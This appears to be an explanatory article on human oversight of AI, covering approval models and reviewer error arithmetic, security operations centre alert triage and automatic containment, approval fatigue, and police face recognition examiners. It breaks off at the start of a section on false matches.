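# Human oversight of AI in security work, and in medical devices where no person can be in the loop

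## What a person in the loop does and what makes it possible

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people approve, watch or correct what an AI system does. It matters most where a wrong output has effects outside the computer, such as a security tool cutting a hospital server off from its network or an insulin pump delivering too large a dose. Many organisations have a person check the output before the system acts on it. This takes time and money, and some medical devices act so fast or so often that nobody could approve each step.

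In cybersecurity, professional opinion favours keeping a person in the loop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that publishes voluntary security guidance, held public workshops in April 2025 and January 2026 on the Cyber AI Profile, its planned guide to AI and cybersecurity. NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop* reports that participants stressed human-in-the-loop processes and training. They also said oversight is hard because an AI system's responses vary and people struggle to interpret its decisions. Participants at the second workshop said human-in-the-loop processes "remain critical at this time" and called them the current standard for AI accountability, although NIST also recorded open questions about how accountability for security outcomes should work. Both accounts report the opinions of people who chose to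 attend, and neither includes a measurement of how many AI errors a reviewer catches.

Between the two workshops, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) worked this view into draft guidance, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. They go through 106 outcomes that a security programme should reach and note what AI changes about each. They want people to check defensive AI for manipulation by attackers, model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) and hallucination (invented content). They also want human review before risk decisions and when a team validates incident reports, and they expect organisations will need human oversight to stay within the law.

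The guidance is still a draft. It drew more than 1,400 comments, and NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposed dropping the draft's priority ratings for each outcome. In November 2026 the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The "SI" in the new name follows a September 29 executive order that told agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" without changing the term's meaning (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*).

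Neither of NIST's accounts covers medical devices, although participants in 2025 asked for versions of the guidance for sectors such as healthcare. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates those devices in the US. MedTech Dive reported that in August 2026 the FDA asked for feedback on how to keep AI devices safe before and after they reach the market, with particular concern about generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content).

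### In, on and out of the loop

With a **human in the loop**, the system's output takes effect only after a person approves it. For example, if a security tool flags a laptop as carrying malicious software and recommends disconnecting it, the laptop stays connected until an analyst agrees.

With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it or reverse its actions. Here the tool disconnects the laptop at once, and the analyst who sees the notice can reconnect it.

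With a **human out of the loop**, no person can intervene in an individual decision, though people design, test and monitor the system. For example, an implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds.

Having a person in the loop differs from having one on the loop in what happens when that person does nothing. If the analyst is away, a tool that needs approval waits while the attack continues, whereas a tool that acts under supervision goes ahead and its mistakes stand. Which is worse depends on the action, so an organisation may sensibly choose differently for different actions within one system.

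The draft Profile mixes the arrangements. For changes that an AI system proposes to a network, Megas and colleagues accept either human approval or a check against policy. They suggest that organisations set criteria for which incident notices can go out automatically and which need human review first, for instance because of legal consequences. Against AI-enabled attacks, they recommend automated blocking and isolation, with further review of the events that the defences flag. Much of this amounts to pre-authorised actions, which people approve in advance, with limits, so that the system may take them without asking each time.

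The labels describe a system's design, and practice can differ from it. A person who approves every proposal within two seconds is still formally in the loop, though they have little time to review them. If a person watching a screen learns of each action only after the damage is permanent, they are effectively out of the loop.

### What the check is for

Organisations commonly say they keep a human reviewer to ensure ethical use, reduce bias and validate results. These goals require different work, and a reviewer can meet one while failing at another, though people tend to treat them as a single task.

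Validation is the simplest task for a person in the loop. The reviewer checks whether an output is correct, such as whether a laptop really has malicious software on it. The reviewer needs evidence besides the output itself. For example, Megas and colleagues recommend that people use data known to be true to check an AI system's estimate of how far an attack has spread.

A person who reviews cases one by one may never notice bias, which here means a pattern of errors that falls more heavily on one group than on another. Suppose a tool that watches for odd logins wrongly flags 1 in 100 office workers each month and 4 in 100 of those who work from abroad. Even if an analyst correctly clears every false flag, staff abroad still go through four times as many investigations per head. To find this out, somebody has to count the flags by group, which is a separate job from reviewing alerts. Reviewers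 can also add their own bias if they believe flags against some colleagues more readily than flags against others.

Ethical use concerns what the organisation does with an output, even a correct one. A tool may correctly detect an intruder on a hospital server and correctly predict that disconnecting the server would stop the intrusion. Disconnecting it could still be wrong if nurses are using the server to monitor patients in intensive care. A reviewer instructed only to confirm the detection will do so without having to consider those patients. Some ethical questions also arise before there is any output to review, such as whether an employer should monitor its staff with such a tool at all.

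The fourth purpose is accountability, which is the one the January 2026 participants named. Megas and colleagues want organisations to make a human responsible for an AI system's actions, and in particular to settle who answers for automated blocking. This does not require anyone to approve each action. A head of security can answer for thousands of automatic blocks she never saw, provided she chose the rules and can change them. Sometimes an analyst's name is on every approval although the analyst had no means of judging any of them, which gives the organisation somebody to blame but no check. So a person in the loop may be the accepted standard for accountability without necessarily making the results more accurate.

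### Four conditions for a real check

Four conditions seem necessary for a reviewer to do any of this. If any one is missing, the check usually becomes a formality.

**The reviewer has the information and skill to judge.** Megas and colleagues want users to understand how a system reaches its decisions, how to recognise its mistakes and what to do about them. They also suggest confidence thresholds for deciding whether an output is reliable enough to act on, and want teams to include explanations and confidence scores when they share findings. These scores help a reviewer decide where to look first, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. They usually come from the system whose output is in doubt, and an attacker who has manipulated the output may have manipulated the score too. A call to the laptop's owner gives the reviewer evidence that is independent of the system.

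Good information helps only if the reviewer reads it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, and researchers have measured it in doctors, among others. It develops easily from reasonable behaviour, because checking a tool closely feels like a waste of time when it has been right the last two hundred times.

**The reviewer has authority and a working route to act.** In the draft Profile, Megas and colleagues want staff to have sufficient authority and resources, and they recommend dedicated channels for escalation during live incidents and agreed triggers for rolling back an AI component. In practice, the route fails at least as easily as the authority. A night-shift analyst may be allowed to lift a wrong block but need a network team that starts work at eight to do it. Authority also depends on how managers respond. If they question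 every override and never question an approval, the reviewer will soon learn that approving is safer. Part of this is law in the European Union, where the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems.

**The reviewer has time before the harm occurs.** The condition is an inequality:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Suppose an alert waits six minutes before an analyst opens it, the investigation takes ten, and isolating the computer takes two, for a total of 18 minutes. That leaves time for a human decision if the intruder needs an hour to reach anything valuable, but not if the intruder needs only ten minutes. A faster investigation would hardly help in the second case, because the wait and the isolation alone take eight minutes.

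Attackers' use of AI reduces the time available for human review. Megas and colleagues list speed and scale among the features that distinguish AI-enabled attacks, and they describe AI agents that carry out the phases of an attack by themselves, from mapping the target to collecting its data. This speed is hard to reconcile with their advice to include human review in incident response. A response can be fast and still include human review if the system takes the urgent, reversible step first and a person reviews it afterwards, which moves the person from in the loop to on the loop. The reviewer then has to finish while the effects of a mistaken action can still be undone.

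**The reviewer can keep up with the volume.** The number of cases multiplied by the minutes each one needs must fit within the staff's available working time. For example, a team that receives 1,000 alerts a day and needs six minutes for each has 100 hours of work a day. Ten analysts with seven productive hours each supply only 70, so 300 alerts go unexamined every day and 1,500 are waiting after five days. The team could instead spend 4.2 minutes on each alert, but the reviewer would then know less about every case. A growing queue also lengthens the time it takes to notice a problem, so a team that can't keep up with the volume will soon notice problems too late.

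AI can reduce analysts' workload, and the draft Profile lists summarizing alerts and routing problems to the right analyst among AI's benefits. But an analyst who saves minutes by reading the system's summary instead of the underlying records loses some of the independent evidence that makes the review useful.

### How many errors remain after review

A reviewer removes some errors and introduces others, and a short formula keeps track of both. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Assume that whatever the reviewer catches, the reviewer also puts right. The share of outputs that are wrong after review is then

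*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the AI's errors that slip past, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer creates.

If an AI produces 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 5%, 50 are wrong and 950 are right. A reviewer who wrongly overturns 2% of the right ones adds 19 errors. If the reviewer also catches 60% of the AI's errors, 20 of those remain, and the total falls from 50 to 39. If the reviewer catches only 30%, 35 remain, and the total rises to 54, which is more than the organisation would have had with no reviewer.

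The break-even point lies where the errors after review equal the errors before it:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f* = *e*

Subtracting *e*(1 − *d*) from both sides leaves (1 − *e*)*f* = *ed*, and therefore

*d* = *f*(1 − *e*) / *e*

With the numbers above, *d* = 0.02 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.38. The review improves accuracy only if the reviewer catches more than 38% of the AI's errors.

One consequence is easy to miss. As the AI gets better, the reviewer's task gets harder, because fewer errors are left to catch while the number of correct outputs that a reviewer can spoil goes up. For a reviewer who wrongly overturns 2% of correct outputs, the break-even point moves like this:

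| AI's error rate | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Share of errors the reviewer must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 8% |
| 10% | 100 | 18% |
| 5% | 50 | 38% |
| 2% | 20 | 98% |
| 1% | 10 | out of reach |

When the system is wrong 1% of the time, it makes 10 errors per 1,000 outputs, while the reviewer adds about 20 by overturning correct ones. Even a reviewer who caught all 10 would therefore leave more errors than the system made alone. The remedy is to overturn fewer outputs, for instance by requiring firm evidence or a second opinion before anyone reverses the system.

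The value of *d* depends on how well the reviewer judges the cases that the AI gets wrong, and people may well find these cases hard too. An analyst who judges 90% of all alerts correctly when working alone might therefore catch far fewer than 90% of the tool's mistakes, and automation bias lowers the figure further.

The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are in security work. If the outputs are alerts, overturning a correct one means dismissing a real attack, and letting a wrong one stand means acting on a false alarm. If dismissing the attack does twice as much harm as acting on the false alarm, the break-even point doubles to 76%. If acting on the false alarm does twice as much harm, for example by causing a needless shutdown, the point drops to 19%. An organisation has to decide how harmful each kind of error is before it can tell whether its reviewers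 help.

Megas and colleagues recommend human review to guard against both false positives (alarms with no attack behind them) and false negatives (real attacks that the tool misses). A missed attack produces no alert, so an analyst who sees only alerts can't catch it. To find missed attacks, someone has to examine a sample of the activity that the tool passed as harmless.

To judge how well the arrangement performs, Megas and colleagues suggest measuring precision (the share of alerts that are real), recall (the share of real attacks that raise an alert) and the rate at which people override the system. The override rate is easy to collect but can be misread. The reviewer in the example who catches 60% of errors makes 49 overrides per 1,000 outputs, 30 of them right and 19 wrong. A reviewer who catches only 20% of the errors and overturns about 4.1% of the correct outputs also makes 49 overrides,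 but 10 are right and 39 wrong, which leaves 79 errors compared with the first reviewer's 39. When all errors count equally, the break-even condition means that review improves accuracy if more than half of the overrides are right.

To apply that test, an organisation must find out afterwards which overrides were right, which takes more work than counting them. It can also plant outputs it knows are wrong among the real ones and see how many the reviewers catch, ideally without telling them which day the test falls on. The number of planted errors needs to be fairly large. With 100, a measured catch rate of 38% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way, and narrowing the margin to five points takes about 360.

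## Analysts who review security alerts and approve responses

In cybersecurity, the people who review AI output mostly work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 publications on how these teams handle alerts and describes three tiers of staff. Junior analysts sort the alerts, more experienced analysts investigate the serious cases, and specialists hunt for intruders who may not have triggered an alert.

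### One alert, from detection to rollback

Suppose that at 2:14 a.m., an accountant's laptop at an insurance company runs a program that nobody there has used before, then contacts an unfamiliar address abroad once a minute. Monitoring software on the laptop records both events, either of which could be innocent. A second system, which collects records from across the company, connects them and raises an alert. No analyst has seen the events yet, but analysts chose the rules and thresholds that triggered the alert.

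The next step is triage, which means sorting alerts by urgency. Some teams now give part of this work to a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in response to text. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built such a system inside a simulated company. The model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as the user's role and usual working hours. It returns a verdict (malicious, benign or needs review), a confidence score, a list of the events it relied on and a summary of at most two sentences. In the basic version, a benign verdict with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert. No analyst sees that alert, so the human is effectively out of the loop, even in a team that requires human approval for every response.

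If the model labels the accountant's alert malicious, the night-shift analyst finds it in a queue. She sees the verdict and summary first and can click through to the underlying records. She has to decide whether the alert is a real attack or a false alarm, or whether a more experienced colleague should look at it.

Much of the information needed to answer this question is missing from the records. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than a decade of fieldwork in which researchers worked as analysts in company and university SOCs. Analysts considered which systems the business depended on, who the users were and what the regulators required, and they often could not explain how they reached a judgement. In the example, the analyst may remember that the finance department is trying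 out new tax software this week, or she may know that the accountant is on holiday, which makes the alert look much worse.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer provides an independent check. A team could show the analyst the events first and reveal the verdict after she records a provisional opinion, though this would add some time to every alert.

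If the alert looks real, the system recommends containment, which means limiting the attack. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual options: blocking an outside address, isolating a computer from the network and revoking an account's access. The analyst sees the proposed action and its target. She should also see who would lose service, for how long, and how to undo the action.

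The analyst has already judged whether the attack is real, and now she must judge whether stopping it this way is worth the disruption. Isolating an accountant's laptop at 2 a.m. bothers almost nobody, but at noon on the last day of the quarter it might keep the company from closing its books. She can approve the action, reject it, choose a narrower one, such as blocking only the outside address, or ask whoever is responsible for the system.

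After approval, a separate component should carry out the action. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built this way for schools and universities, where many people can share one network address and a careless block can cut them all off. The system checks a list of protected addresses when the alert arrives and again immediately before it acts, in case someone has added an address since. It also records the approval separately from the technical result, because an approved block can still fail. The analyst therefore has to confirm that the targeted device is offline.

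The last step is rollback, which restores the laptop's connection but not the accountant's lost working hours. Blocks in Huynh and colleagues' system expire after a set time, and the system can reverse them earlier. The analyst decides when it is safe to reconnect the laptop. If the program turns out to be the tax software, she reconnects it immediately and notes the reason so the same alert does not wake somebody tomorrow. If the program is malicious, the laptop stays offline until someone has cleaned it and changed the accountant's passwords.

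In 30 laboratory measurements, the system's own processing took about 33 seconds per alert on average. In a real SOC, most of the delay would probably come from waiting for a person.

### Alerts that nobody opens

All of this assumes that somebody opens the alert. In *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a paper from the security training company SANS, Fuchs (2026) says that large organisations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day. Citing SANS's 2025 survey of SOCs, he reports that two-thirds of teams cannot keep up and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated.

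The SANS Institute's summary of the paper includes a calculation for a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take 750 hours to review, which would require nearly 94 analysts working eight-hour shifts without breaks. But Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, found that a fully staffed SOC most commonly has 2 to 10 people and that 79% of SOCs run around the clock. If ten people each work 40 hours a week, a SOC that never closes can have only two or three of them on duty at a time.

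Companies that sell AI for security paid for many of these numbers, so they need some caution. TandemTrace sponsored the SANS paper, which uses TandemTrace's product as its illustration. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a study that another seller, Crogl, sponsored. The average organization in that study received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them and investigated 37%. That is about 229 investigations per person per day, or roughly two minutes each in an eight-hour day, so even the alerts that count as investigated can't have received much attention.

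A third seller, Prophet Security, reports a much lower volume of alerts. In its survey of 250 security professionals, the median organisation received only about 100 a day (Kohgadai, 2026, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*). Part of the gap may arise because a few huge organisations can pull an average far above the median. Companies may also differ in whether they count alerts before or after software merges duplicates. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports that respondents to this survey still left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and that 60% said an uninvestigated alert had later turned into a serious incident.

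The true volume is therefore very uncertain, but the share of alerts that no person examines ranges from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds across these surveys.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's computers produce a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. A very good detector flags 99% of the malicious events and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. That gives about 10 real alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, so about 1% of its alerts are real.

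In general, if *r* is the share of events that are malicious, *t* the share of malicious events that the detector flags and *f* the share of harmless events that it flags, then

probability that an alert is real = *rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

When *r* is tiny, the share of alerts that are real depends almost entirely on *f*. Raising *t* from 99% to 100% in the example adds one real alert every ten days. For half of the alerts to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 0.001%, a hundredth of its value in the example.

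Stefan Axelsson applied this base-rate problem to intrusion detection in 2000, and Ndichu and colleagues still consider it a main cause of alert fatigue. They cite measurements from one large SOC, where about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. At that rate, a team that receives 4,330 alerts a day would get one from a real attack roughly every two days.

Under these conditions, an analyst who dismisses every alert unread will almost always be right, and the fieldwork shows analysts moving toward that practice. Ndichu and colleagues summarise studies in which analysts wrote blanket rules to suppress whole classes of alerts, skimmed the queue by severity and relied too heavily on their tools' severity scores. Each habit saves time but makes it easier to miss an intruder whose activity looks minor. Albanese and colleagues also connect burnout to repeating fixed procedures on alerts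 that are mostly false.

Managers can make this worse through what they measure. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) found that the number of incidents handled was the most commonly reported SOC metric for the tenth year running. An analyst can raise that number by closing cases quickly, whether or not the closures are correct.

Better filtering before alerts reach analysts helps a great deal, and it doesn't necessarily require a language model. In Canale's simulated company of 200 people, simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A method that added up weak signals about the same person or machine, and gave less weight to rules that fire constantly, found 62% of attacks with only 30 false alarms a day. A team that can read 50 alerts a day would be much better off with the second method, despite the attacks it misses.

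Adding a language model as the last stage cut false alarms by about another 90%, to about three a day. But depending on the model, it also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. For most organisations, missing those attacks outweighs the benefit of fewer false alarms. Analysts could easily overlook the problem, because they would notice only that their queue had become short and unusually accurate.

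Canale got better results by limiting in advance what the model could close. High-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only at a confidence of 0.9 or more. Together with improved detection in the earlier stages, these limits cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day over three simulated periods. The earlier stages detected 127 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the model lost none of the other 25. In three new simulations, it lost four. But the limits did little about attacks that never raised an alert. The whole system detected 88% of the attack types that Canale used to tune its rules and 17% of the types held back.

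Analysts therefore need sources other than the queue. When Crowley asked in 2026 what triggers a response, 77% of respondents named reports from users and 63% named evidence staff found while hunting for threats.

### When to act without asking

A simple rule shows whether a system should contain a threat immediately or wait for an analyst. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *D* the damage that waiting adds, and *C* the harm from wrongful containment.

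If the system acts at once and the attack is real, it loses nothing by comparison, because the analyst would have contained the attack anyway. If there is no attack, the organisation pays *C*. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − *p*)*C*. If the system waits, a real attack costs an extra *D* and a false alarm costs nothing, so the expected cost of waiting is *pD*. The system should act at once when

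*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose an alert has a 90% chance of being real, and waiting would add $50,000 of damage if it is. The expected cost of waiting is 0.9 × $50,000 = $45,000. If the alert concerns an office laptop and wrongly isolating it would cost $20,000, the expected cost of acting is 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000, so the system should act. If the alert concerns a hospital's records server and a wrongful shutdown would cost $1 million, the expected cost of acting is 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000, so the system should wait.

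Rearranging the inequality gives the probability above which acting is right:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

The threshold is 29% for the laptop, so the system should isolate it even when the alert is more likely false than true. For the server it is 95%. A single confidence threshold for a whole organisation will therefore be badly wrong for some of its machines, although it is simple to configure.

The rule needs an accurate *p*, and a model's stated confidence can be a poor estimate of it. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Two commercial models scored 0.25 and 0.18. The small models that Canale trained for the task stated a confidence of 0.9 on every alert. These estimates are too inaccurate to use for the hospital server, where the decision depends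 on whether *p* is 90% or 96%.

*D* depends on how long the wait is and what the attacker is doing. If the intruder on the hospital server has started to encrypt patient records, waiting may cost far more than $50,000, and above about $111,000, acting at once becomes the better choice for the server. *C* is the hardest to estimate because it falls mostly on people outside the security team. A million dollars is a poor measure of the harm from a delayed diagnosis, and a hospital may reasonably decide never to disconnect certain systems automatically.

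The rule also assumes that the analyst eventually gets the answer right. Suppose analysts mistakenly dismiss 10% of real attacks, and each dismissed attack costs $500,000. The expected cost of waiting to act on the server then rises from $45,000 to $85,500, still below the $100,000 cost of acting at once. If they dismiss 15%, it rises to $105,750 and the system should act at once. So the case for asking a person depends on how well that person decides, and it is weaker when tired analysts approve or dismiss by habit.

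### How fast intruders move, and a test of both policies

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that tracks intrusions, measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes, down from 48 the year before, and the fastest took 27 seconds. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that in one intrusion the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike has an interest in showing that attackers are fast, but even if typical intruders are slower, some spread too quickly for anyone to approve a response first. A team that takes 18 minutes to notice an alert, investigate it and isolate the computer would beat the average intruder but be far too late for the fastest.

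In November 2026, Canale compared the two policies in a simulation with 73 attacks over a day and a half. The detectors had found 39 of the attacks. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the other, the system isolated the affected machine or account at once if the language model called the alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closed the alert if the model called it benign, and sent the rest to a person.

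| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast and needed less than a tenth of the reviews. At ten minutes per review, it would save almost 12 hours of work a day. But it contained only about half as many attacks, largely because the model closed alerts about real attacks. It also took 16 actions a day, 2 of which were against harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an urgent fault. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced this to 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrongful.

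The simulation probably overstates how well human reviewers perform. Canale gave them realistic delays but describes no fatigue or mistakes on their part, and 76 reviews a day is a light load compared with the volumes in the surveys. The 28.7 minutes results from the delays Canale assumed, so its closeness to CrowdStrike's 29 minutes is a coincidence.

The simulation also makes automatic containment look more accurate than it would be in practice because, as Canale acknowledges, the simulated company suffers far more attacks than a real one. In the simulation, 14 of the 16 daily actions were justified. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the system would take about 0.14 justified actions a day and still 2 wrongful ones, so only one action in 15 would be right. A company that switched on automatic containment because it was right 88% of the time in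 a test with many attacks could end up mostly isolating its own staff. The human reviewers would suffer too, because nearly all of their roughly 33 alerts a day would be false.

### The case for autonomy and the case for approval

The best argument for letting the system act without approval is that waiting is also a decision, and often an unexamined one. If a team requires an analyst to approve every response but opens only 37% of its alerts, the other 63% get no response.

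AI systems have also done serious security work unaided. Ghanem cites the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose rules barred human help. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced acceptable repairs for 68% of those they found. This evidence applies only partly to containment, because a program can test a repair immediately by running the software again, but no such test shows whether a 2 a.m. login to an accountant's account was genuine.

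The first reason to require approval is this lack of a test. Often only a person knows the facts that would settle the matter, and an analyst can ask that person where the system can't. A second reason is that automated errors multiply. If a faulty rule treats a routine software update as an attack, a system that acts alone may isolate 3,000 laptops within a minute, whereas an analyst would probably become suspicious after the third. The people who get cut off are also usually not the ones who set up the tool, which is a reason to have someone consider their interests first.

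*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a tool for finding security flaws whose makers advertised it as needing no human input, even though their own staff reviewed its reports before submitting them. A buyer who believes this claim may remove a check that the makers relied on.

The argument for approval would be stronger with good evidence that analysts working with AI make better decisions than either does alone. The SANS paper cites research in which mixed teams did about 25% better, but that research is on human-AI teams in general. Controlled experiments on security analysts are rare. Ndichu and colleagues list a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, a language-model assistant for analysts, but they class it as vendor evidence. They also found that only a small part of the research tests tools in working SOCs. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert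 Triage* (2026) reports that few experiments have tested how confidence displays change analysts' decisions to escalate. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how many of an AI's mistakes a working analyst catches, which is the most important number here.

SOCs have adopted the tools anyway. Of the 444 respondents to Crowley's 2026 survey, 79% use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have made it a defined part of their operations. The other users work with it informally, often with no agreed way to check its output. Crowley thinks an analyst who trusts a tool is a greater risk than a bad tool, because confident-sounding, well-written errors may go unnoticed.

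### Pre-authorised, reversible actions

Most of the disagreement over approval disappears when people consider particular actions. Isolating an office laptop for an hour and shutting down a hospital server are both containment, but they have little else in common. Teams can approve actions like the first in advance, with limits, and keep requiring individual approval for actions like the second.

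A pre-authorised action for the accountant's laptop might let the system isolate any office laptop for up to 60 minutes if two separate detectors agree. The system needs approval to isolate more than five laptops in an hour, and it never isolates machines on a protected list. It notifies an analyst immediately, and she can reconnect the laptop with one command. The hourly cap keeps the faulty rule from isolating 3,000 laptops, and the time limit ends a mistaken isolation even if nobody reads the notice. If the attack is real, though, the time limit also lets the intruder back onto the network, so an unanswered notice should go to a second person before the hour is up.

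Reversibility helps by lowering *C*. Suppose the system blocks only the hospital server's new outgoing connections for 15 minutes instead of shutting the server down, so that staff can still read records. A wrongful block might cost $30,000 instead of $1 million, though blocking a real attack might prevent only half of the $50,000 in damage. Blocking is still worthwhile, since the expected saving is 0.9 × $25,000 = $22,500 and the expected cost is 0.1 × $30,000 = $3,000. The analyst then has 15 minutes to decide about the full shutdown, with less at stake.

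Ghanem suggests five criteria for deciding which actions can go ahead without a person: how serious the consequences are, whether the action is reversible, how urgent it is, whether the result can be verified, and how exposed the decision is to an attacker. The act-or-wait rule captures the first three reasonably well. The other two concern how much to trust the estimate of *p*, and a high urgency score shouldn't outweigh them.

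Huynh and colleagues put a version of this into practice. Fixed rules set the severity of each alert and select the response, while the language model only explains and advises. High-risk alerts can move quickly to containment if the policy and safety checks allow it, medium-risk alerts wait for an administrator, and low-risk alerts go on a watchlist. In the laboratory, the rules routed all 30 test cases correctly. Because these tests began with simulated alerts, they show that the system follows its rules, but not that the rules are good.

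Mild responses can achieve a lot. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a simulated factory in which isolating the wrong device could halt production. The system could respond to weak signs of trouble by demanding a stronger login, recording remote sessions or watching certain traffic more closely. Harsher steps, such as restricting commands to the machines, needed an operator's approval. Across 1,000 simulated attacks, intruders affected the physical process in 24.7% of cases with fixed defences and in 3.3% with the graded ones. Ghanem was testing their own design in simulation, so real factories may see a smaller benefit, but starting with mild steps makes sense anywhere because asking for a second password delays a legitimate engineer by only a few seconds.

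Analysts may dislike some ways of sharing work between people and automation. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*. The analysts preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated and showed little desire for anything in between. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend introducing automation gradually. These preferences don't show which arrangement works best, but they fit pre-authorised actions fairly well, since the system handles some actions entirely and leaves others to people. They fit less well with tools that do half of an investigation and then wait for a person.

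### How repeated requests wear down attention

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI system's requests stop paying attention to what they are approving. Much of the paper's evidence on AI agents comes from programmers who supervise coding tools, so the size of the effect in security work is unknown. But conditions in a SOC are, if anything, worse, because the shifts are long, the requests look alike and most of the alerts are false.

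Removing some approval requests can make human oversight stronger. Suppose an AI system investigates 40 alerts a day and asks for permission five times on each, four times to look something up and once to contain a threat. The analyst receives 200 requests, 160 of which are very unlikely to do harm. By the time a dangerous one arrives, she may be approving requests out of habit. If the team authorises the lookups in advance, she has only the 40 containment requests to review, and each is worth reading.

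Fewer requests do not solve every problem. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people lose the skills and situational awareness they need to step in, because the system does the work that would have maintained them. An analyst who has not investigated a routine alert for a year may be poorly prepared for a difficult one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training people to recognise their own fatigue, adding deliberate friction to important decisions and preserving the skills the work requires. In a SOC, analysts could regularly investigate some alerts from scratch, without the AI's verdict.

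If a team's approval records show that analysts have approved the same type of action 200 times and never refused, the action may be safe enough to authorise in advance, or the analysts may have stopped reading the requests. Before changing anything, the team should have someone reinvestigate a sample of the 200 without seeing the original decisions.

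## People who check face recognition and weapon detection matches

An analyst who wrongly isolates a laptop can reconnect it within minutes, but releasing someone who was wrongly arrested doesn't give back the months they spent in jail or a home they lost in the meantime. Many police forces that use face recognition therefore have a rule that a match is only a lead, which an officer must confirm with other evidence. Some schools that use AI to look for guns on camera have a person check each picture before anyone calls the police. Both checks are supposed to protect the people the system flags.

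### How a face search works

A face search starts with a photo of an unknown person, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. The software turns the face into a set of numbers and uses them to compare it with every photo in a database, called a gallery, which may hold mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures from social media. It gives each photo a similarity score and returns the highest-scoring ones as a ranked list of candidates. An examiner then either picks the candidate they judge to be the same person or rejects them all.

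Matching a traveller to their passport photo at an airport gate is easier than a police search, because it takes only one comparison. A police search may take millions, and the culprit may not be in the gallery at all. If so, every candidate is an innocent person who was listed because they resemble the culprit. The examiner has to tell apart faces that the software selected for their similarity.

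The best wrong match looks more like the person being searched for as the gallery grows. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) searched for people after removing their photos from the gallery. On a scale where identical images score 1, the best wrong match averaged 0.18 in a gallery of 500 photos and 0.41 in one of 24,000. Police galleries can be far larger. The search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan covered 49 million photos and listed him ninth among the 243 candidates given to the examiner.

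Better face recognition software can make the examiner's task harder. Argueta and colleagues cite an experiment by Clothier and colleagues, who compared candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. The strangers on the newer lists looked more like the person being searched for. Examiners using those lists found the right person less often when he was there, and were more likely to pick a stranger when he was not. A police force that upgrades its software may therefore need better examiners.

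### Why some groups face more false matches

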